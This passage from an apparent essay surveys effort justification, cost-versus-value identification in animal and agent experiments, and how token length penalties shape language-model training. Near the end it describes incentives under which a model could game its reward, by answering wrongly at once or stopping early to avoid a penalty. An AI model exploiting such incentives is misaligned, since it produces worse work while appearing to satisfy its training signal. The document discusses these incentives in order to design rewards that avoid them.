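The size of a reward can also affect how much effort people think it takes to get. In *A computational account of why more valuable goals seem to require more*, Bioud, Tasu and Pessiglione offered people payments for treadmill routes that varied in speed and slope. In the first experiment, which had 22 participants, payments ranged from €0.01 to €5. People decided whether to accept each route and then estimated how much energy it would take. They had practised making these estimates and could earn a bonus for accuracy, and the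 payment was unrelated to the route's difficulty.

Higher payments led people to give higher estimates of a route's effort, even for routes they declined. The researchers had expected people to underestimate the effort for well-paid routes, as people often do when they are keen on a project. The result was the same in the second experiment, with another 24 people, where the threat of a larger loss also raised estimates. In the statistical model, the coefficient for the route's true effort was about 15 in both experiments, and the coefficient for payment was 2.0 in the first and 2.8 in the second.

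The effect remained in the second experiment, where a slot-machine animation showed participants that chance decided which payment went with which route. This makes it less likely that they simply assumed better-paid work is harder. The effect was also no stronger in people who believed that effort and reward go together in life. Playing music that participants found more or less exciting made no difference either, which counts against the idea that they mistook excitement about the money for a sign of hard work.

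Bioud and colleagues think that people automatically work out how much effort a goal deserves and partly confuse that with how much it requires. Suppose someone's cost of effort is 8E², where E is the fraction of their maximum effort. The most they would be willing to exert is 50% of their maximum for a reward of 2 and 75% for a reward of 4.5. If they estimate the effort a route requires by weighting this limit at 10% and the true effort at 90%, they will judge a route that takes 50% to take 50% for the smaller reward and 52.5% for the larger. An observer who knew the true effort might conclude that this person undervalues large rewards, when the error is in their estimate of the cost.

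### When cost makes a reward seem better

Psychologists call it effort justification when people value something more because they worked or suffered for it. In a 1959 experiment, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills had female students join a discussion group about sex. To get in, some had to pass a test by reading obscene words aloud, some read milder words, and some had no test. All then heard the same deliberately dull discussion. Those who had read the obscene words rated it about 98 on average, compared with 82 after the mild test and 80 after none.

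The IKEA effect is similar. In 2012, Michael Norton and colleagues reported that people who assembled a plain storage box bid an average of 78 cents for it, while people who received one ready-made bid 48 cents. In another experiment, people who had to stop before finishing the box bid less than those who completed it, so effort alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce the effect.

Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman looked for both effects in one experiment, reported in *Effort Can Have Positive, Negative, and Nonmonotonic Impacts on Outcome Value*. Participants chose between money and an item that required climbing a varying number of stairs. Some had experienced the effort and could see the item, while others only imagined both. When the effort and item were real, more climbing lowered the item's value for people who had yet to climb and raised it for people who thought of the climb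 as already done.

Individuals varied a great deal. For some, a little effort raised the item's value and a lot lowered it. Marcowski and colleagues describe this with the formula

value = x × [1 + ωδ₁E^γ₁ − (1 − ω)δ₂E^γ₂]

where x is the item's value without effort. The first E term is the benefit of effort, the second is its cost, and ω sets the balance between them. If the benefit term is 0.5E and the cost term is E², an item worth 10 without effort is worth 10.6 at an effort of 25%, 10 again at 50%, and 5 at full effort. The formula fitted individual choices better than earlier ones, but it's flexible enough to fit many shapes. Choices also can't reveal ω by itself, because a larger ω has the same effect as a larger δ₁ and a smaller δ₂.

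Animals sometimes show a similar preference. In 2002, Alex Kacelnik and Barnaby Marsh trained starlings to fly back and forth between two perches for food. On some trials, a key of one colour appeared after four one-metre flights, and on others a key of another colour appeared after sixteen. Pecking either key gave the same food. When the birds could later choose between the colours without flying, they tended to prefer the one that had followed sixteen flights. This is close to an ideal test of standing valuation, because the food and the costs were equal when the birds chose.

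The evidence that pigeons prefer cues that follow more work is mixed, and the effect is unreliable at best. In 2000, Tricia Clement, Thomas Zentall and colleagues reported that pigeons chose a colour that had followed 20 pecks over one that had followed a single peck about two-thirds of the time. Marco Vasconcelos and colleagues failed to replicate this in 2007. Zentall's group replied that the effect may need longer training, but Vasconcelos and Peter Urcuioli didn't find it even after extensive training.

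People can also learn to like effort itself. Robert Eisenberger's theory of learned industriousness holds that if hard work is regularly followed by reward, the feeling of effort becomes rewarding too, and the person works harder at other tasks. Georgia Clay and colleagues tested a version of this in 2022. They linked pay to effort for only some participants, then gave everyone a different task with no reward for effort. Participants whose pay had depended on effort chose harder problems. The first experiment had 121 participants, and five online experiments with 1,457 people gave further support.

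### Dissonance, contrast or learned reward?

The traditional explanation of effort justification is cognitive dissonance. People are uncomfortable thinking they suffered for something worthless, so they persuade themselves that it was worth having. This explanation fits Aronson and Mills's students better than it fits starlings, unless birds also feel a need to justify what they did. Dissonance theory has also had replication problems. In 2024, a project with 39 laboratories and 4,898 participants repeated a classic test in which people write an essay against their own views. People who felt free to refuse changed their attitudes no more than people who had little choice. That experiment didn't involve effort, so it weakens the general theory more than it weakens effort justification.

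Another explanation is contrast. Food improves a tired, hungry bird's state more than a rested one's, and the bird may remember the improvement instead of the amount of food. Suppose a bird's well-being is the square root of its energy reserves. After four flights it has 16 units, and a meal of 9 raises its well-being from 4 to 5. After sixteen flights it has 7 units, and the same meal raises its well-being from 2.65 to 4. If the bird stores 1 for the first colour and 1.35 for the second, it will prefer the second even when it no longer has to fly.

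If this is right, effort shouldn't be necessary, and anything that puts the animal in a worse state should have the same effect. Kacelnik's group found in 2004 that starlings preferred a food source they had learned about while hungry to an equally good one they had learned about while less hungry. In 2006 they reported a similar result in locusts, where self-justification is an unlikely explanation.

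Learned industriousness instead predicts a liking for hard work that carries over to new tasks. Clay and colleagues' results fit this prediction. Neither dissonance nor contrast easily explains them, because people whose pay didn't depend on effort also worked and were rewarded. But learned industriousness doesn't explain why a bird would prefer one coloured key over another when neither requires any work.

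The learning effect that Jarvis and colleagues describe also explains the starling results poorly. It raises the learned value of an uncertain reward by giving wins more weight than losses, but the starlings got food every time, and the learned value of a certain reward ends up the same at any learning rate. Contrast therefore seems the best of these explanations for the starlings. The human results probably have several causes, including the inference that something hard to get is likely to be good.

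### What an artificial learner could share

An ordinary value learner wouldn't develop the starlings' preference. It would value each colour by the return that follows, and the flights are over by then. Both colours lead to the same food, so their values would become equal. Only the states before the flights would have different values.

A different training method could produce the opposite of the starlings' preference. Suppose a network learns to predict the total return of a whole episode from what it currently sees. The colour that follows sixteen flights always appears in episodes with higher costs, so the network would rate it lower. If an agent used those ratings to choose between the colours when no flights were required, it would have a cost-discounted valuation.

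Learned industriousness does not require a body. If harder tasks gave more reward in training, an agent that generalises from task difficulty would predict more reward from new hard tasks too. This could look like a preference for difficulty, though enough experience with hard tasks that give little reward should remove it. A designer could also reproduce the monkeys' reference point with a running average of past effort, or make learning rates depend on effort, but standard learning algorithms do neither.

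Dissonance would require an agent to represent its own past choices and to tend to make its opinions fit them, and a maze agent does neither. A language model might imitate such reasoning because people's writing contains it, without having anything like the discomfort that is supposed to cause it.

Contrast depends on an internal state that changes how good a reward is. Most artificial agents lack such a state. A coin in a maze, for example, is worth the same however far the agent has walked. Designers can add one, for example by giving a robot more reward for charging when its battery is low. If the robot remembered how much reward it got at each charger but not how low its battery was, it could come to prefer a charger at the top of a hill to an identical one at the bottom, because the climb would have drained its battery.

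## How can an experiment separate a low valuation from a high cost?

A robot that keeps driving past the charger at the top of a hill may place a low value on that charger, or it may value it highly but avoid the climb. Watching the robot pass the hill repeatedly won't show which, so the experimenter has to change the cost of the climb.

### What choices can reveal

A standard model of choice makes the problem precise. It sets the log-odds of choosing goal B over goal A (the logarithm of the chance of B divided by the chance of A) equal to

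b × [(vB − vA) − k × (cB − cA)]

where vA and vB are what the goals are worth to the agent, cA and cB are the costs of reaching them, k is the weight the agent gives to each unit of cost, and b is how consistently it takes the better option. An agent with a b of zero chooses at random.

Suppose A is 2 steps away and B is 8 steps away, and an agent chooses A 73% of the time, so its log-odds of choosing B are −1. With b fixed at 1, at least three different agents would choose this way.

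| vB − vA | k (per step) | Log-odds of B when it is 6 steps further away | Share choosing B at equal distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 88% |
| 0 | 1/6 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 50% |
| −1 | 0 | −1 − 0 = −1 | 27% |

The first agent prefers B and dislikes walking, the second has no preference, and the third prefers A and doesn't mind walking. We can distinguish them by testing each one at an equal distance from A and B, but not by collecting more data in the original layout.

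If the agent chooses B 88% of the time at equal distance, its log-odds of choosing B fall from 2 to −1 over 6 steps, or by 0.5 per step. They reach zero, the indifference point, when B is 4 steps further away than A, so B's advantage is worth 4 steps of walking to this agent.

Varying the cost reveals only that b × (vB − vA) is 2 and b × k is 0.5. An agent with b = 2, vB − vA = 1 and k = 0.25 would behave identically. To measure worth in units of reward, the experimenter could add a known amount to B's reward, let the agent learn about it, and see how far the log-odds rise.

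Kireyev (2026) encountered this scale problem in *PriceBench* when fitting such a model to the hotel bookings of 28 language models. Language models that chose consistently had large weights on both price and quality, which made them look highly sensitive to both. Dividing the weight on review scores by the weight on price cancels b. On that measure, at a reference price of $250 a night, GPT-5.4 would pay $107 for one extra point of review score, and the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano would pay $500. The measure was almost uncorrelated with how decisively a model chose.

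The user pays for the hotel, so the price isn't an action cost to the model, but the arithmetic is the same. Kireyev also found that the shape of the cost term varied. Of the 21 models that clearly preferred lower prices, ten fitted a formula in which each dollar counts equally, ten fitted one in which each percentage change counts equally, and one was a tie. It is therefore safer to test two goals at equal cost than to extrapolate from tests at unequal costs, because the extrapolated result depends on which shape is assumed.

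The identification problem also arises more generally in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that take better actions more often but have some chance of taking any action. They prove that any value function can be paired with a reward function that would produce exactly the observed behaviour. In a maze with 100 squares and 4 moves per square, the reward function has 400 unknown numbers. The four choice probabilities in each square must add up to 1, so the agent's behaviour provides only 300 independent facts, which leaves 100 numbers free.

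An observer who knows how random an agent's choices are can determine its reward up to a constant by watching it under two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives exact conditions for when two or three environments are enough. Changing the length of the path to B is one way to create a second environment.

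These proofs assume that the agent acts optimally for the same reward in both environments. But an agent with outdated cached values doesn't act optimally after B moves closer. An observer who relied on the theorem would conclude that B gives the agent little reward, when the agent hasn't learned that B is now easier to reach.

Even a perfect measurement of vB − vA doesn't show what caused the difference. An agent may favour A at equal cost because B used to be far away, or because A is red and the network learns about red quickly. To find the effect of past cost, the experimenter has to compare agents that experienced different costs.

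### How infants infer worth from effort

Infants solve a simple version of this problem when they infer an agent's preferences from its effort. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) showed 80 infants animations of a character and two targets. The character jumped a low barrier to reach one target but refused to jump a medium one. For the other target, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one.

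An observer needs both the jumps and the refusals to rank the targets. If the barriers take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort to jump, the first target is worth between 1 and 2 units to the character and the second between 2 and 3. From the jumps alone, an observer would know only that the first is worth at least 1 and the second at least 2, so the first could still be worth more.

In the test, both targets stood at the same distance on flat ground. Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them, and these infants looked for an average of 27.0 seconds when the character chose the target it had made less effort to reach, and 21.6 seconds when it chose the other. The character had reached both targets equally often, so the infants couldn't have relied on counting its visits.

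Liu and colleagues ran three versions of the experiment to find out what the infants used to measure cost. In the first, the character jumped over barriers of different heights, but a higher barrier also means a longer and faster jump. In the second, the character climbed ramps of different steepness, with distance and speed held equal. In the third, it jumped across gaps of different widths, which removed the extra height. All three gave the same result. The researchers also compared several computational models of the infants, and only one with general quantities for both cost and reward could account for all the findings.

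Their model gives an action the utility R − C, reward minus cost, and then works backwards from the character's choices with Bayes' theorem:

P(R, C | action) ∝ P(action | R, C) × P(R, C)

The last term is what the observer believed about rewards and costs beforehand. If the observer knows little about the costs, the same action fits many pairs of R and C. The barriers helped because an infant could see which one was higher.

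Researchers have since given similar tests to machines. The benchmark *AGENT* (2021) tests whether a model can infer an agent's preferences from videos of its behavior. According to *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023), in one type of trial the preferred target is costlier to reach in the opening videos, and the costs are then equal in the test. A model that passes can infer another agent's preferences, but its score doesn't measure how costs affect the model's own preferences.

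Experiments can also be harder to interpret when participants infer worth from effort. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* varied how hard a task was for the character who received help. The paper acknowledges that toddlers may have responded to the difficulty itself, or may have inferred that a character facing a steeper hill had a stronger desire to reach the top.

### Levers, barriers and titration

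Experimenters who work with animals can set the costs themselves. In a progressive-ratio test, the animal has to press a lever more times for each successive reward, and the last requirement it completes is its break point. In *Accumbal Adenosine A2A Receptors Enhance Cognitive Flexibility by Facilitating Strategy Shifting*, mice had to press 1, 2, 4, 6, 9, 12, 15 and then 20 times for successive drops of sugar water, and so on. The session ended after an hour, or earlier if a mouse went three minutes without pressing. A mouse with a break point of 20 has made 69 presses for eight drops.

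It is tempting to read the break point as the worth of the reward. But if each press costs k and the animal could be doing something else worth u, it should stop when the number of presses reaches about

(v − u) / k

If v is 10, k is 0.2 and the agent has no alternative, the break point is 50. Adding an alternative worth 4 lowers it to 30. Without that alternative, a stiffer lever that raises k to 0.25 lowers it from 50 to 40, and in both cases the reward is still worth 10.

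Both effects occur in real animals. Salamone, Correa and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics*, report that rats pressed much less for their favourite pellets when ordinary chow was freely available, and that placing the lever higher lowers break points. *Quantitative analysis of performance on a progressive-ratio schedule* reports that the break point also depends on how quickly the requirement increases, and that researchers disagree on how long a pause must last to count as stopping. *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* warns against comparing break points for different rewards.

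The results from a T-maze with a barrier are easier to interpret because the rat has a choice. In the version Salamone and colleagues describe, one arm holds four food pellets behind a barrier and the other holds two with no barrier. Rats with reduced dopamine activity choose the two pellets more often. This could be because they care less about food, weigh effort more heavily, have trouble climbing, or have forgotten which arm is which.

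Three control conditions separate these explanations:

- With no barrier, the same rats mostly chose the four pellets, so they remembered the arms and still preferred more food to less.
- With the barrier in place and nothing in the other arm, they climbed over it, so they were able to.
- In a similar study with mice, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors reduced choices of the larger reward when only that arm had a barrier, but had no effect when both arms had one.

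In the formula, the cost term disappears when both arms have a barrier or neither does. A manipulation that affects choices only when the costs differ has probably changed k, not vB − vA. The inference is weaker if the animals choose the larger reward almost every time, because a moderate fall in its value might not change their choices noticeably.

Other experimenters have added controls for side effects. The 2026 study *Effects of chemotherapy on cognitive and physical effort-based decision-making tasks in rats* used barriers of 10, 20 and 30 cm. Chemotherapy can damage nerves and might have made the feel of the barrier unpleasant, so the researchers put a flat piece with the same texture in the easy arm. They also varied which side the barrier was on from rat to rat. In *Unilateral medial frontal cortex lesions cause a cognitive decision-making deficit in rats* (2014), Croxson, Walton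 and colleagues damaged the frontal cortex on one side of the brain and found a large change in decisions about effort. In separate tests, these rats did not tend to turn to one side. Rats with damage to dopamine cells on one side did, yet they made normal decisions about effort.

Titration adjusts the options until the animal is indifferent. Bardgett and colleagues developed a version of the barrier task in 2009 in which each choice of the larger reward led the experimenters to reduce that reward or raise the barrier on the next trial, until the rat switched. Salamone and colleagues describe another version, which offered two pellets for one press or four pellets for 2, 5, 10 or 20 presses. If a rat is indifferent at 10 presses, the two extra pellets are worth nine extra presses to it. The log-odds are zero at that point whatever the value of b, so rats with the same tastes have the same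 indifference point even if some choose more erratically than others.

*Cash or Comfort?* (2025) applied this idea to language models that had to decide how much money would make up for an inconvenience to the user. It defines the price as the payment a model accepts half the time. For pain at half the tolerance threshold, four models began to accept at €1 to €5, GPT-4o wanted almost €150, and Mixtral refused altogether. In at least one scenario, every model also became less willing to accept when the inconvenience fell to zero, and models often explained that free money seemed suspicious. A curve fitted only to nonzero inconveniences would have missed this drop, which is another reason to test the case of interest directly.

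### Helping across a desert

The closest test on artificial agents is in a paper on morality, *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023). It examines whether an agent that helps another is motivated by helping or by something else it gains. Its example is a charity volunteer who may be there to impress a date. If the date moves to another location and the volunteer stops coming, the volunteer probably wasn't motivated by the charity.

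The researchers built a small two-dimensional world with two agents, red and yellow fruit, and trees and shrubs. The tall agent can reach all the fruit and digest both colours, but can't tell the colours apart. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit. It can't reach into trees, can't distinguish trees from shrubs, and succeeds in only 30% of its attempts to pick from a shrub. The researchers counted it as helping when the short agent tried and failed to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent then picked that fruit and dropped it, and the short agent ate it.

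The cost of helping came from a desert. When it was present, yellow fruit grew only on one side and red fruit only on the other. The tall agent couldn't eat while crossing it. In training, the desert's size was either 0 or an odd number from 1 to 15. In tests, it had even sizes from 0 to 20, so the agents faced new sizes both within and beyond the training range. Their network weights no longer changed during tests, but the networks had a memory that let them adapt to each desert.

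Mao and colleagues gave the tall agent a reason to help by penalising it for being better off than its partner:

reward = own reward − β × max(own recent reward − partner's recent reward, 0)

Recent reward is a running total that loses 2.5% at each step. The three tall agents had β values of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, so a tall agent whose running total is 4 higher than its partner's loses 3, 2 or 1 points per step, respectively.

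The agent with the highest weight consistently helped more than the middle one as the desert grew. The agent with the lowest weight stopped helping once there was a cost. The test therefore ranked the agents in the order of the weights the researchers had given them, which is some evidence that sensitivity to cost can reveal a difference in motivation.

The amount of helping doesn't show that the agents differed only in how much helping was worth to them. Under this formula, the tall agent can also shrink the penalty by eating less. If a fruit gives a reward of 1, eating it raises the running total by 1, then 0.975, then 0.951, and these add up to 40 over time. An agent that stays ahead throughout would lose up to 10 points for that fruit with a β of 0.25 and up to 30 with a β of 0.75, before discounting. An agent misses fruit while it is in the desert, and this matters less if it loses points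 for being ahead. A higher β can therefore raise the value of helping and lower its cost at the same time.

Desert size is also only a rough measure of cost. The tall agent can live on yellow fruit as well as red, so it could in principle cross once and stay on the side where its partner needs it. The agents also see only nine squares ahead, so a wide desert may keep the tall agent from seeing its partner's failed attempts as well as raise the cost of responding to them.

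Mao and colleagues set two conditions for saying that one agent behaves more morally than another. The more moral agent must be less sensitive to the cost of helping, and it must still respond sensibly to cost when doing something morally neutral. They tested only the first condition, so they say they can't yet conclude anything about the agents' moral cognition. An agent that kept crossing the desert might simply be inflexible. They suspect that the tall agents would carry on as before even if the short agent were removed.

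The experimenters could easily add a neutral task by placing a fruit that only the tall agent wants on the far side of the desert and recording how its trips decrease as the desert grows. If trips for the fruit decrease quickly and trips to help decrease slowly, inflexibility can't explain the difference. They would also need more agents, since they trained only one tall agent at each weight.

There seems to be no direct follow-up, but *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) manipulates cost in a useful way. It compares five types of agent, some of which avoid hazardous areas for moral reasons, and repeats the experiment without the time penalty for crossing those areas. With the penalty, an amoral agent completed less of its assigned task than expected, and the repeat showed that the penalty was the cause. Two of the hazard-avoiding types still differed without the penalty, so the penalty couldn't explain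 that difference.

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, let three Claude models explore four virtual rooms of letters. One room had topics the model had said it liked, and the other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism. In one condition, after four letters, each visit to the favourite topics began to cost 20 coins from a budget of 200, while the coding and repetitive rooms cost 10 and the criticism room cost 2. Sessions without fees show which rooms the models choose when all cost the same, so the design can in principle separate a preference from a response to price. It has no later stage in which the fees are removed, so it can't test whether a room that used to be expensive stays less attractive.

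### Training two groups with opposite costs

A direct test needs two goals, A and B, with the same reward, and two groups of agents. During training, A has a low action cost and B a high one for the first group, and the costs are reversed for the second. The experimenter then switches learning off and offers both goals at equal cost.

If the first group chooses A 70% of the time and the second 30%, their log-odds of choosing A are 0.85 and −0.85, so past cost has moved each group by about 0.85 towards the goal that used to have the lower cost. If both groups choose A half the time, past cost has no effect on their current choices. If the first group chooses A 30% of the time and the second 70%, the agents have come to favour the goal that used to have the higher cost, as the starlings did.

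Real results are unlikely to be so symmetrical, because networks learn about some colours and shapes faster than others. The two groups make it possible to remove that effect. With LA₁ and LA₂ for the log-odds of choosing A in each group,

carry-over = (LA₁ − LA₂) / 2

built-in preference for A = (LA₁ + LA₂) / 2

| Choices of A, group 1 | Choices of A, group 2 | Carry-over | Built-in preference for A |
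|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0.85 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.85 |
| 80% | 55% | 0.59 | 0.79 |

With only the first group, an experimenter would misread the third row as a strong effect of past cost.

These numbers are still on the scale of b. They can be converted to steps by varying the distances in the test and measuring how much each extra step lowers the log-odds of choosing a goal. If each step lowers the log-odds by 0.2, a carry-over of 0.85 means the agent will walk about 4 steps further for the goal that used to be easier to reach. The conversion also keeps the comparison from being distorted if one group chooses more consistently than the other.

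The agent should collect each reward equally often in training, since it would otherwise get more practice at reaching a nearby goal. The simplest way is to put only one goal in each training maze and alternate between the goals until the agent has reached each one, say, 50,000 times. The training distances should also overlap, so that both goals are familiar at the test distance. If the low-cost goal is 2 to 6 steps away and the high-cost goal is 4 to 8, the agent will have met both at 5 steps, the test distance.

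If the agent collects the same number of rewards from each goal, and the average distances are 4 and 6, it takes 200,000 steps towards the low-cost goal and 300,000 towards the high-cost one. Its network therefore gets more updates with the high-cost goal in view. A second version could avoid this by placing both goals at the same distance and varying the ground. The agent might lose 0.1 points per step on smooth ground and 0.5 on visibly rough ground. In training, rough ground surrounds only the high-cost goal, and in the test all the ground is smooth. The goals then match in distance, delay and practice throughout, and differ only in the penalty during training.

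An agent trained with one goal at a time never has to choose between goals, so nothing in its training stops a carried-over preference from appearing. A useful follow-up would train further groups in mazes that contain both goals at varying distances, where favouring the wrong one loses reward. The preference would be much more surprising if it still appeared after this training.

### Ruling out other explanations

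Poor navigation to one goal can look like a preference for the other. Suppose an agent heads for A and B equally often but completes 95% of its trips to A and 80% of its trips to B. A then accounts for 54% of completed trips. Scoring the agent's first move at a fork, as Mini and colleagues did in their hand-edited mazes, reduces this problem. The experimenter should also place each goal alone at the test distance and check that the agent reaches both equally reliably.

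Mini and colleagues' mouse may have responded to how close the cheese looked as well as to the length of the path. The test mazes should therefore equalise the number of steps and the straight-line distance. Other mazes could use walls to vary the straight-line distance while keeping the number of steps fixed. If an agent's choices change across these mazes, it is responding to something other than cost.

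The agent may also be acting out of habit. If it mostly found the goal with the lower action cost on its left, it may simply turn left. Randomizing the goals' positions in training helps, as does showing every test maze twice with the goals swapped. The problem can be serious, since five of Kireyev's 28 language models chose whichever hotel came first in at least 88% of the tasks. Another kind of habit leads the agent to the old goal whatever it is now worth. The devaluation test used on rats would detect this.

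In the equal-cost test, an agent that ignores cost and one that accounts for it perfectly might both choose A half the time. When B is moved further away, the first still chooses at random, while the second chooses A more often. A result of 50% is therefore good evidence against carry-over only if the agent's choices respond to distance elsewhere in the test.

Discounting shouldn't create a preference between two equal rewards at equal distances, but it can enlarge or shrink an existing one. One set of agents could have a step penalty without discounting, and another could have discounting without a penalty. If only one set shows carry-over, that would suggest whether the penalty or the discounting causes it. The version with rough ground also helps separate the two, because the delay is the same for both goals.

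Finally, each group needs many separately trained networks, because two networks trained on the same mazes from different random starting weights may end up with different preferences. Suppose preferences vary across networks with a standard deviation of 0.8 in log-odds, and the experimenter tests each network in 200 mazes. With 3 networks per group, the estimate of the carry-over has a standard error of about 0.33. With 20 networks per group, it falls to 0.13. Testing the original 3 networks in 2,000 mazes each would hardly change the standard error, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from differences between networks.

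### Changing the cost during the test

If the two groups differ at equal cost, the experimenter can then test whether the agents are relying on outdated cached values by switching learning back on, lowering B's cost, and counting the trips to B an agent needs before it changes its choice. A planner that knows about the change needs no trips, while an agent that uses cached values has to experience the new cost first.

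An agent with memory can keep adapting after its weights are fixed, as Mao and colleagues' agents did in new deserts. The experimenter should therefore also clear such an agent's memory between test mazes, or the agent may correct its valuation partway through the test.

A stronger test of planning gives the agent the new information somewhere other than the starting point, since a quick switch alone doesn't prove that it plans. The experimenter could place the agent halfway along the route to B, let it discover a new door that leads almost to B, and remove the agent before it reaches B. When returned to the start, a planner can combine what it learned about the door with what it already knows about B. A learner with cached values has never experienced a better trip from the start, so its cached value there hasn't changed.

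The same method works with rewards. The experimenter could place the agent next to B, let it collect a larger reward than before, and return it to the start. Agents that store successor features should pass this test but fail the one with the door.

| What the agent has learned, away from the start | Planner | Successor features | Cached values |
|---|---|---|---|
| B now pays more | Switches | Switches | Doesn't switch |
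| A new door shortens the route to B | Switches | Doesn't switch | Doesn't switch |

The agent should choose immediately after this experience, because a learner with cached values will look like a planner if it has time for replay.

### Reading the network's value estimate

Like the agents in CoinRun, Mao and colleagues' agents have a critic, and its estimates of the return can show where a preference comes from. Suppose both goals give a reward of 10 and each step subtracts 0.5. In training, the low-cost goal was 4 steps away on average and the high-cost goal was 6, so their average returns were 8 and 7. In the test, both goals are 5 steps away, so the correct value of each is 7.5.

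| How the network estimates value | Formerly cheap goal at 5 steps | Formerly costly goal at 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Separates the reward from the distance | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Goes only by which goal it sees | 8 | 7 |
| Averages the two | 7.75 | 7.25 |

The second row shows what a cost-discounted valuation would look like inside the network, which has attached the average past cost to the goal's appearance. The experimenter could see how far it does this by plotting its estimates against distance for each goal. A network that keeps cost separate from the goal's appearance would give the same line for both goals, starting at 10 and falling by 0.5 per step.

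A low estimate can be correct. If the agent still wanders on its way to the formerly costly goal, it earns a lower return there. The experimenter should therefore compare each estimate with the return the agent actually earns in the same maze.

The critic's estimate also doesn't cause the choice once learning is off, because the actor picks the actions. The actor and critic may have learned different proxies, as they did in CoinRun. If the value estimates are equal and the agent still heads for the goal that used to have the lower action cost, the preference probably lies in the action probabilities learned in training, and the agent may never have valued the other goal less.

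## What counts as an action cost for a language model?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Models trained to reason write out their working before they answer, often using thousands of tokens. Each token takes computing time, but whether it also reduces the model's reward depends on how its developers trained it. A maze agent with a step penalty loses reward on every step, while a language model may lose none by writing another thousand tokens.

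### Who bears the cost

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) estimated what eight models cost their users. On programming tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every effort setting, charges at the highest setting averaged $1.24 per task. Adding the user's waiting time, valued at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour, raised the total to $4.62, assuming the user does nothing else while waiting.

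The operator or user bears these costs. The costs can't directly shape what the model has learned, because its weights don't change while it works. A user can mention the price in the prompt, and the model may respond to it as information about someone else's money.

Tokens are an action cost for the model only if they affect its reward in training. Developers can subtract a penalty for length, or give no credit to an attempt that runs past a limit. Long tasks can also lower the reward without any such rule, because they give the model more chances to make a mistake.

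A token limit can be either kind of cost. According to Sun and colleagues, Qwen3's developers enforce one by interrupting the model's reasoning during use, which saves money but does not train the model. Kimi K3's developers penalise attempts that exceed a token budget during training, so the model can learn to stay within it. An operator's bills can also affect the next model indirectly, by leading developers to add a length penalty to its training.

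### How a length penalty can favour worse answers

*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a standard reward formula with a length penalty:

reward = 1 − λ × length, if the answer is correct

reward = 0, if it is wrong

Length is the number of tokens, and λ is a small penalty per token. Suppose λ is 0.0001 and the model can attempt a problem in two ways.

| | Tokens | Chance of a correct answer | Reward if correct | Average reward |
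|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attempt | 1,000 | 70% | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Long attempt | 4,000 | 90% | 0.6 | 0.54 |

The short attempt earns more on average, although it is wrong three times as often. The long attempt is better only if λ is below about 0.00007.

This formula discourages long answers less on harder problems, because it doesn't penalise wrong answers for their length. If the short attempt succeeds 5% of the time and the long one 15%, their average rewards are 0.045 and 0.09, so the long attempt is still better. If the penalty were subtracted from every answer, right or wrong, the averages would be −0.05 and −0.25. The model would then do best to write a wrong answer immediately, much as the car in Mountain Car does best to leave its engine off.

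*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a controller that steers a model's reasoning and could avoid a penalty for going over budget by stopping on questions it hadn't solved. The paper therefore also penalises wrong answers that leave much of the budget unused. *HMPO* (2026) warns that a naive length penalty produces short, incorrect answers, and it rewards brevity only when the answer is correct.

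The effect of a penalty also depends on the training method. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method many developers use. The model attempts the same problem several times, and training strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose all four attempts at an easy problem are correct, two with 1,000 tokens and two with 4,000. With λ at 0.0001, the short attempts score 0.9 and the long ones 0.6. The average is 0.75, so the long attempts become less likely. On a harder problem, one short attempt and one long attempt are correct, and the other two are wrong and score 0. The average is now 0.375, so the long correct attempt becomes more likely. The penalty therefore discourages long reasoning mostly on problems the model already solves reliably.

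These comparisons are only between attempts at the same problem. If every attempt at a task takes 4,000 tokens, every correct attempt loses the same 0.4, and the task is at no disadvantage to one that takes 1,000. A model trained this way can learn shorter routes to an answer without learning to avoid long tasks, unless its training includes prompts that let it choose between tasks. GRPO also uses the group's average reward in place of a learned value function, so there is no stored value for past costs to lower. Any lasting preference for low-cost tasks would have to lie in the model's action probabilities.

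### Limits, shared budgets and long tasks

A length limit can give tokens near the end a much higher action cost than tokens at the beginning. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for one that exceeds the limit, before a further adjustment for length. Suppose a model close to the limit could guess now and be right 30% of the time. If it continues, it has a 25% chance of running over, and otherwise it will be right 70% of the time. Guessing is worth 0.3 and continuing is worth 0.75 × 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.275, so the model does better to guess. If running over scored 0, continuing would be worth 0.525 and would be the better choice.

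*Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) gives several problems one shared token budget, with no penalty per token. Suppose three problems share 6,000 tokens, and the model needs 2,000 on each for a 70% chance of answering correctly. Using an extra 1,000 on the first raises its chance to 80% but leaves the third unfinished, so the average score falls from 0.7 to 0.5. If each problem needed only 1,500 tokens, the extra 1,000 would fit within the budget and raise the average to 0.73. A token therefore has an action cost here only if using it leaves too few for another problem, whereas an explicit penalty applies to every token.

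Long tasks have an action cost even without a budget or penalty, because the risk of a mistake grows with each step, as it did on long paths through the maze. Under group comparisons, this would teach the model to prefer a 50-step solution over a 200-step solution to the same problem, but it wouldn't by itself teach the model to prefer problems that need only 50 steps.

### What length penalties do to accuracy

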